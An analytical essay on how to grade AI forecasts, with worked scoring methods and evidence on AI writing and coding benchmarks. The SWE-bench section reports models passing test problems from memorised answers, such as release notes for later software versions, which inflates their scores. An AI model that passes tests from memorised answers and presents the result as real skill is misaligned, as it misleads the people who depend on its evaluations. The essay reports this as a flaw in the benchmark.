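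Some published criteria are much shorter than the invented one and still work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member counts an article as finished if it is good enough to use in practice after at most two rounds of comments from colleagues. The forecast gives this a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about late 2028 or early 2029. The criterion specifies the standard and how much human help is allowed, but only the forecaster can apply it. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* instead uses outside evaluations, including METR's, to judge its forecast of a 90% chance that agents will complete eight-hour software tasks at least half the time by the end of March 2027.

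A definition can also specify whom the AI is compared with and how much it may cost. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines artificial general intelligence as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human would cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition.

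Forecasters can avoid relying on judges of quality by choosing a statistic. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) depends on whether, by the end of 2033, real US output per person has grown by at least 15% within a year. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. But a statistic like this measures AI's effect on the economy, and AI could write better than any novelist without changing it.

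### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

One real criterion that has to cover both ordinary and extraordinary work comes from a bet announced in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. The bet is between Gary Marcus, a writer and scientist known for scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

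The tasks come in three levels:

- *Ordinary adults.* Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- *Experts.* Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
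- *The most accomplished people.* Write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide which tasks count, and may take months. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

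These terms settle the cost and much of what counts as acceptable human help. They are less precise about quality, which could decide the bet. AI can fail only two tasks, so even if it completes all six in the first two levels, it must also complete two of the last four, including at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. In *Something's Coming*, August (2025), a screenwriter who votes for the Oscars, admitted to having no precise way to separate an Oscar-caliber screenplay from a pretty good one. Anyone forecasting the result therefore has to predict the judges' taste as well as the technology.

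Marcus and Brundage have since clarified two tasks. The biographies and obituaries must match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries. The two also eased the proof task, which had covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. AI must now translate all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but those papers may rely only on results already in the computer libraries or traceable to them with little extra reading. Changes like these are easiest to make fairly while neither side knows who will benefit.

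The bet still had more than a year to run in December 2026. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and possibly none had solved any. Taylor graded that claim separately in *2025 in AI predictions* and agreed, but noted that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

Two results in mathematics have since become possible candidates. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. On that account, the proof fails the condition of little or no human involvement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may be a better candidate, although the judges would have to decide whether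 solving an old mathematical problem counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery.

The evidence on games is mixed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, agents won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software built for that game. Neither result shows that AI can master almost any new game within hours.

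### Step 2: grade it under two readings

Even a careful criterion leaves borderline cases, so a grader should record both a strict result, which requires every condition to be met, and a lenient one, which requires only the main claim. According to Lee, the *State of AI Report* marked its ten forecasts from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. That is a success rate of 20% on a strict reading and 70% on a lenient one. The report's rule is to grade a forecast on all its conditions, so that meeting the easiest one isn't enough.

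In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose time-horizon forecast proved too low that year, also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. She gave five about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. One of the 20% forecasts was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the papers alone.

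Cotra decided in Planned Obsolescence that AI had met the forecast in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That may be true, but nobody else can check a forecaster's memory of what she meant. A grader with only the published wording would have reason to wait for a paper.

When a prediction can be read in more than one way, the rest of the essay sometimes shows which reading to use. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that frontier AI would be proprietary. The claim was still true if "frontier" meant only the very best models. The grader used the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy conclusions depended on it, but told readers about the choice and invited them to dispute it.

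At least two people should grade each milestone without seeing each other's answers, so that any disagreement shows where the result is in doubt. Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, which disagreed on whether an agent could organize a child's birthday party. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer but recorded the result as unclear.

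Prediction markets have to settle on one answer so they can pay out bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says a Kalshi staff member decides whether an event meets the criteria, while Polymarket relies on a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winners, so each has a reason to guess how the others will vote. They can usually expect the others to vote for the true answer, but in a borderline case they might not.

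A forecaster's concession doesn't settle a milestone either. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three to one, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce number theory papers on its own that matched those published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months into the bet. Litt said that AI had not yet reached the milestone but would very soon. A scorecard should list the concession as a change of forecast and keep the milestone open.

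Litt also found a gap in the wording. He had imagined that a system able to write one paper of that quality could write any of them, which he now says is definitely untrue. A strict criterion would specify how many papers the system must write, and in how many areas.

### Step 3: score the dates

A forecast with a probability can be scored with the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

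Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% to sound confident gives 0.30, and saying 50% to be cautious gives 0.25.

In the ten-task bet, Brundage offered odds of ten to one, at which he would break even with a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If AI does eight of the ten tasks, a forecast of 91% will score 0.01 and one of 17% will score 0.69. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.83 and 0.03.

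But the odds are only a rough guide to what Brundage believed, because both men promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from the odds.

Many forecasts use words where the formula needs a number. Redwood Research thought some of Anthropic's statements about powerful AI by early 2027, such as "we expect", sounded like more than 50%, while others, such as "could", sounded more like a substantial chance of perhaps 25%. If the event doesn't happen, a 55% forecast scores 0.30 and a 25% forecast scores 0.06.

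For a milestone that could arrive in any of several years, a forecaster can give a whole distribution of dates. Metaculus did this in mid-2026 for the first "weakly general" AI system, with a median of September 2027 and a range from September 2026 to November 2029. Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone arrives by the end of year t. The date-distribution score adds up a Brier score for each year:

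Sum over years t of (F(t) − o(t))²

where o(t) is 1 if the milestone has arrived by the end of year t and 0 if it hasn't. In an invented case, it arrives in 2026:

| Year | F(t) | o(t) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2026 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2028 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2029 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 0.61 |

More than half of the total comes from 2026, by which the forecaster gave the milestone less than a 50% chance of having arrived. If the milestone had arrived in 2029, the same forecast would have scored 1.21. Totals are comparable only if they cover the same years, since each extra year can add to the error.

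A chart without probabilities has no F(t). If a grader assumed that its author was certain, F(t) would jump from 0 to 1 in the predicted year, and the score would equal the date error in years. In the invented case, a prediction of 2027 would score 1 and a prediction of 2028 would score 2. The formula would add no information to the date error, and nothing in the chart would justify assuming that the author was certain.

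Such a chart can be given only date errors, meaning the year of arrival minus the predicted year. The grader should report both the average error and the average size of the errors with the signs removed, because early and late arrivals can cancel out:

| Medium | Predicted | Arrived | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2024 | 2026 | +2 |
| Code | 2025 | 2025 | 0 |
| Images | 2026 | 2024 | −2 |
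| Video | 2027 | 2027 | 0 |

In this invented timeline the average error is zero, which looks perfect, but the average size is one year.

### Step 4: score the order

The same invented timeline predicted text, code, images and video, in that order, and they arrived as images, code, text and video. Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree by comparing every possible pair:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

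C is the number of pairs that arrive in the predicted order, and D is the number that arrive in the opposite order. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a complete reversal scores −1. Four media make six pairs. Video comes after each of the other three, as predicted, so C is 3. The other three pairs (text and code, text and images, and code and images) arrive in the opposite order, so D is also 3, and τ = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0.

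Unlike the date errors, tau doesn't change if everything arrives two years early, so reporting both separates a misjudged speed from a misjudged order.

With four items, tau is a crude measure. A forecaster who ordered them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of a perfect score. Tau also depends on which items are included. Without video, the predicted order of the other three is exactly backwards, and tau falls from 0 to −1. If everybody expected video to come last, including it gives the forecaster credit for an easy prediction.

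The simplest rule for ties is to leave out any pair of milestones that the chart puts in the same column and report how many pairs remain. Under this rule, Sequoia's 2030 column leaves no pairs to score, so a grader would have to use earlier cells.

### Milestones that are not due yet

People grade most timelines before they end, and counting only the milestones that have arrived makes the timelines look too slow. Suppose a forecaster dates six milestones to 2028, and they arrive in 2026, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2030. The forecast is exactly right on average. But someone who checks at the end of 2026 finds one arrival, two years early, and someone who checks a year later finds two, on average a year and a half early. The late arrivals that balance these aren't counted until 2029 and 2030.

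Cotra graded the 2026 forecasts in August, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have come true but could not yet have failed. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Her method is more careful than counting only the milestones reached, because she also considered how close the unfinished tasks were, but judging an unfinished task to be "on track" is itself a forecast.

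A scorecard that counts only settled forecasts can mislead in the other direction. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and one (20%) had come true. If all six open forecasts came true, the rate would rise to 64%. Forecasts with the earliest deadlines are the first to fail, so an early scorecard can include too many of the boldest ones.

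The remedy is to select milestones by their predicted dates, regardless of what happened. A milestone due in 2025 but still missing at the end of 2026 counts as at least one year late. For probability forecasts, the sum should stop at the same year for every milestone, whether or not the milestone has been reached. In the worked example, stopping at the end of 2026 gives 0.40.

### Milestones that share a cause

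Ten correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem if one advance made all ten come true. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records an earlier bet by Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who both expected slow progress at the time. They would win if no more than one of several events happened before 2026. Two of the events were a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and a score above 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

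A single better model could pass both tests, so requiring two events may protect less against a fluke than it seems to. If each event had a 30% chance, both would happen 9% of the time if they were independent, but 30% of the time if the same advance decided both.

When n milestones have an average correlation r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten milestones with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Nobody knows the true correlation between, say, Sequoia's text and code rows, but language models produce both, so it is probably high. In the ten-task bet, following a film and following a novel are close relatives. Cotra admitted setting two video forecasts too near each other, because a system that can make a convincing ten-minute film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute one.

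A grader can group milestones that share a cause, average the scores within each group, and then average the group results. Because the grouping is a judgement, the grader should publish it before scoring.

### Choosing what to grade

Hindsight can bias a scorecard before scoring begins, because people remember the predictions that turned out brilliant or ridiculous. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately records the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate describes only those, and quieter forecasters might have done better. Taylor found that most of the collected predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, but acknowledged that the collection was a convenience sample and that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive soon.

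The best protection against selective scoring is a list of predictions fixed in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions at the start of 2018 and promised to review them every year for 32 years, which makes it hard to leave out the ones that turn out wrong.

The same applies to choosing milestones to represent general progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that earlier successes in mathematics might have been only the problems that happened to be easy for AI. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test long before, so no one could have picked it to fit the result. Yudkowsky added that a week earlier forecasters were still predicting 2035, which would be an error of nine years.

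Setting the list of milestones early doesn't remove every bias. Cotra warned in Planned Obsolescence that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

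## Text: average writers and professionals

The last two milestones in Sequoia's text row are final drafts better than the average person's by 2025 and better than professional writers' by 2030. The best evidence on both comes from blind comparisons, in which a person and a model write from the same brief and readers choose between the texts without knowing which is which. This method suits writing because its quality is hard to specify in advance but fairly easy to compare. The results for office documents, literary passages and whole books differ so much that each has to be judged separately.

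### Office and commercial writing

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with professionals on everyday work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including editors and journalists. The average task takes a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison. Some experts could probably still guess which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

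In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The top score had reached 70.9% by December 2025, when Arora (2025) examined the benchmark in *GDPVAL*. In updated results, the best model scored roughly 74%.

GDPval counts ties in the model's favour, so a model equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If experts called a tenth of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly, the model would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 therefore trailed the professionals by a little more than the gap between its score and 50%. At a score of 74%, experts preferred the professional's work in only 26% of pairs, so the model won more often than it lost unless nearly half of the pairs were ties.

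The late-2026 rankings don't continue this series because they compare models with one another rather than with professionals. They come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of GDPval and scores models on the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, nine more than the runner-up. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 51% of comparisons between the two.

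GDPval is also only partly a test of writing. Claude's advantage was mostly in formatting and layout, and experts most often rejected its work for not following instructions. Every task came as one complete request, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* also counts the self-contained tasks as a limit on GDPval's realism.

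In 2025, AI came close to matching experienced professionals working in their own fields on this benchmark. These professionals would do much better than an average adult on the same document, so the result is good evidence that AI had already passed the average person on this kind of text, although the benchmark did not include average adults.

### Facts the model gets wrong

Factual errors limit AI much more in office writing, journalism and textbooks than in fiction, where readers expect invention. An invented court case, for example, can ruin a legal brief.

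Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures how often models guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates leave out every question the model got right, so they are not error rates for whole articles. Suppose an article needs five details that the model doesn't know, and the model guesses as often as it did on the test. At a rate of 59%, it would make up about three of them, and about 1% of such articles would contain no guesses, compared with about 82% at a rate of 4%. A model that can look things up will have fewer details to guess, but an editor can't tell from the prose which details it looked up.

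Models also miss facts in documents they are given. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer professional questions from 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got credit for 33.2% of tasks.

That may be better than it sounds. If each document had one task with about 13 criteria, and the misses were independent, a model that met 92% of the criteria would complete only about a third of the tasks. Work of that standard, a strong second draft in the chart's terms, is useful, but somebody has to find the 8% of criteria it misses.

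### Literary passages

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a companion study, with more judges, to the contest Chakrabarty and Dhillon described between language models and 28 trained writers. Each passage could be up to 450 words. The prompt included 20 excerpts from the imitated author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The writers received $75 per passage and had no time limit.

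The models first received the same prompt as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages blind and had to pick one from every pair. The writers never judged their own passages.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of a judge choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since every judge had to choose one of them, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If p is the share choosing AI, it equals

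(p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means that 58% of the choices went to AI. The shares for fine-tuned models below are the paper's own estimates, and the others come from applying this formula to its odds ratios:

| Judges | AI method | AI passage better written | AI passage closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompt only | 27% | 29% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 58% | 74% |
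| General readers | Prompt only | 57% | 51% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 70% | 80% |

The trained writers' 58% for quality is the most important figure for the professional milestone, but it is a narrow win, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reported a larger swing among their expert judges, from 82.7% preferring the human writing to 62% preferring the AI. The two studies have too much in common to count as independent confirmation.

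The human writers were also at a disadvantage because they were imitating somebody else. In the published test of quality, students compared the AI passages with other students' imitations of famous authors, not with the authors' own work. Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan* instead describes graduate students as preferring AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz to the writers themselves. A trained writer might do better with a story and style of their own.

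However, the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were far behind the best systems of late 2026, so the 27% for prompting alone could well be out of date.

Ordinary readers also preferred AI writing in a larger test, a 2026 *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. More than 86,000 readers compared passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. Sampling error among readers is tiny, but they all judged the same five pairs. The blogger mleddy (2026) complained in *AI or Humans?* that an AI had picked the human passages and that some weren't especially good. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) added that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour people for now.

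Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one of six complete short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. With only three stories on each side, one weak human story could account for much of the difference.

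### Why the verdicts conflict

Earlier studies had contradicted one another for years. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) sorted them by who wrote and who judged, and the type of judge explained much of the disagreement. In 2024, ordinary readers preferred AI poems even to Shakespeare's, while critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's. In another study, ordinary readers rated a small language model's writing above that of average human writers, which is close to a direct test of Sequoia's 2025 milestone. The 2025 experiments found the same split between ordinary readers and experts, who agreed only after the models were fine-tuned.

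Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked the judges to explain their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and how images or sentences contributed to the meaning. A model that writes smoothly but relies on clichés will please the general readers but annoy the trained writers, and fine-tuning removed much of what annoyed them. The detection program Pangram recognized 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

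General readers also disagreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. On the quality of prompted passages, the trained writers reached 0.41 and the general readers 0.08. So the 57% in the table is a slight preference among people with very different tastes, and it is poor evidence that the AI passages were better by any standard they shared.

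Readers' familiarity with AI matters too. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 people couldn't reliably tell AI news articles from human ones. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy. As more readers get used to AI prose, they may come to dislike stylistic tricks they now enjoy.

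A story written by AI may be good on its own and still resemble hundreds of others from the same model. A comparison of two passages can't reveal this weakness, but a magazine editor reading many submissions will notice it. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found an early sign of it in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, some with the option of getting up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated the stories in that group 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written without AI, but they were also more alike.

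*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long identical phrases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same request look similar. Part of the effect remained under a stricter baseline, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Sameness seems to be a real problem, but a smaller one than first reported, and one that users can reduce.

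Labels affect readers' ratings as well. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who tended to think less of a text when they learned that a machine wrote it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between stories labelled as human, which averaged 4.72, and those labelled as AI, which averaged 4.52. But it had only about 250 readers across three conditions, too few to detect a modest penalty, so it is weak evidence against the larger set of experiments.

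If people rate text lower because it is labelled as AI-written, that is more relevant to adoption than to capability, since the words are the same either way. The label could still do writers serious harm. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI.

Using a language model as the judge would make these tests much cheaper, but it would bias them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a blind comparison of stories, the AI judge's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 qualities tested and strongly favoured AI-written stories. Claims that AI has overtaken professional writers therefore need to be based on human judgments.

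### Whole books

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because they thought the models of 2025 could not sustain coherence, themes and plot over thousands of words without help. They expected models to manage this eventually. *Fabula* (2026) reports that writers have also complained about repetition, clichés, missing subtext and predictable, moralizing endings, but it says newer models are improving.

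Fine-tuning on an author's sentences may not fix all of that. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with 51,336 AI-generated ones and could still tell them apart after removing the surface style, because the models made different narrative choices. The prompt in the passage experiment specified what would happen, so a win on a 450-word passage doesn't test whether a model can decide that itself, as a novelist must for every scene.

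The evidence on complete books comes mostly from prizes and sales, where nobody controls how much a person contributed. Yu keeps a list of prizes in *Award-Winning AI Literature*. The most impressive book-length case is a Japanese web novel that won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in the publisher AlphaPolis's 2025 fantasy contest. Its author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of it. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition. Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won the Akutagawa Prize in 2024, is sometimes cited as a similar case, but AI produced about one of its 143 pages.

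The web novel suggests that mostly AI-written fiction can win over judges and readers in a popular genre, but it doesn't show how many drafts the author threw away or rewrote. A new French award, the Prix Pascal, won't separate the author's contribution from the AI's either, since it is for fiction co-written with AI, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026).

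AI-written books are common. *StoryScope* reports that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. The true share could be higher if some authors used fine-tuned models, whose passages Pangram rarely caught. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it. If the detector was right, a major publisher had judged a mostly AI-written book good enough to sell, though its editors presumably worked on the text first.

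Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated a median cost of $81 to fine-tune a model on one author and generate 100,000 words, while their trained writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the work of steering the model and editing its output into a book.

### Grades for the two milestones

Under the lenient reading, AI's finished short texts only have to beat the comparison group's in blind tests. Under the strict reading, AI has to do the same in all the main kinds of writing, including books, without human corrections.

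| Milestone | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person by 2025 | Met on time | Missed |
| Better than professional writers by 2030 | Met around the end of 2025, about five years early | Not yet met; open until 2030 |

On a strict reading, the 2025 milestone was missed because the text had to be "final". By the end of 2025, AI wrote better than most adults, and few adults could produce a coherent novel either. But someone still had to check the facts and repair the structure of a model's long documents. The textbook author in Interconnects found this with whole chapters even in 2026.

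The evidence for the lenient pass on the professional milestone is weaker. The pass is based on GDPval, where most of the professionals were not professional writers, and on a result in which trained writers early in their careers narrowly preferred fine-tuned passages. A grader who required established authors writing in their own style would leave that cell open too.

The strict grade will probably depend on books. The closest tests in published forecasts are the bestselling novel in the AI Impacts survey and the screenplay in the Marcus and Brundage bet. August thinks the screenplay would have to stay original and emotionally honest over 120 pages. A blind comparison of complete, unedited books would be better evidence than either test, but it would be expensive because each judge would have to read at least two books.

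## Code: from completing lines to finished products

For the last two milestones in its code row, Sequoia predicted that AI would produce a draft product from a description by 2025 and a final product better than full-time developers' by 2030. Researchers have collected far more results on code than on prose because a computer can check a program by running tests. Most of those results concern small repairs to existing programs, though, and a model that does these well may still be unable to build something people want to use.

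### From lines to applications

Programmers have had automatic code completion since the 1990s. Microsoft's IntelliSense, introduced in 1996, looked up which names could come next, so it couldn't write anything new. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, used a language model to predict the next lines. That model, OpenAI's Codex, could also write whole functions from a short description. *Vibe Coding* reports that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 test problems on the first attempt.

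Tools then began to edit whole projects. In Cursor, a code editor that has worked this way since 2023, an AI reads and edits the project's files while the developer checks the results. The command-line agents of 2024 and 2025 need less supervision. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits files, runs the tests and tries again until it finishes or gets stuck.

Browser services such as Bolt.new and Lovable, both released in 2024, generate a complete web application from a description and run it at a web address. Users don't have to look at the code, so these services are very close to what Sequoia meant by "text to product".

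### Repairs to existing programs

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known test of fixing bugs. Each of its 500 problems is based on a bug that someone reported and a developer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its fix passes them all.

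OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people assigned to each, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years. The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 80.9% at the end of 2025, though progress had slowed by then.

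OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem description, so a correct fix without that name would fail.

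About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models of late 2025 were within three points of that. The 85% that AI 2027 forecast for mid-2025 was therefore probably unachievable without inside knowledge, though the actual score was also well below 84%.

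Some models had memorized information about the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned release notes for a later version of the software, which named a setting that the tests required. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. Because flawed tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, a gain of a few points in late 2025 is very weak evidence of better programming.

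OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If both figures are right, the model must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were too lax or it had seen the answers.

### Changes a maintainer would accept

Open-source maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's shared code, and they have to maintain that code afterwards. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were real submissions. It concluded that maintainers would reject many changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

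Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says they spent over 40 hours on each task. The second version, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter rules. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than the first version's.

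In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), each AI-written change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, such as correct behaviour or sensible design. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

FrontierCode's prompts are deliberately incomplete. A prompt might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and the model is supposed to find and fix both, as a careful developer would. Many other coding benchmarks spell out everything the program must do. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists the special cases to handle and requires the result to run at least 5,000 times faster than the original.

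In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its changes that a maintainer would merge is probably higher. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero and no change can score above 100%, so if all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of the changes cleared every blocking criterion. Changes that clear them can still lose marks elsewhere. If those changes averaged 80%, for example, then about 61% of all changes cleared the blocking criteria and the other 39% had a fault serious enough to prevent a merge.

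Larger tasks and stricter rules also widened the gap between models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, while the score of the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

It's hard to say what a full-time developer would score. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found edge cases that the merged changes had missed. Some of the developers' changes would presumably lose marks too, so an AI score of 49.1% doesn't prove that AI is worse than the developers.

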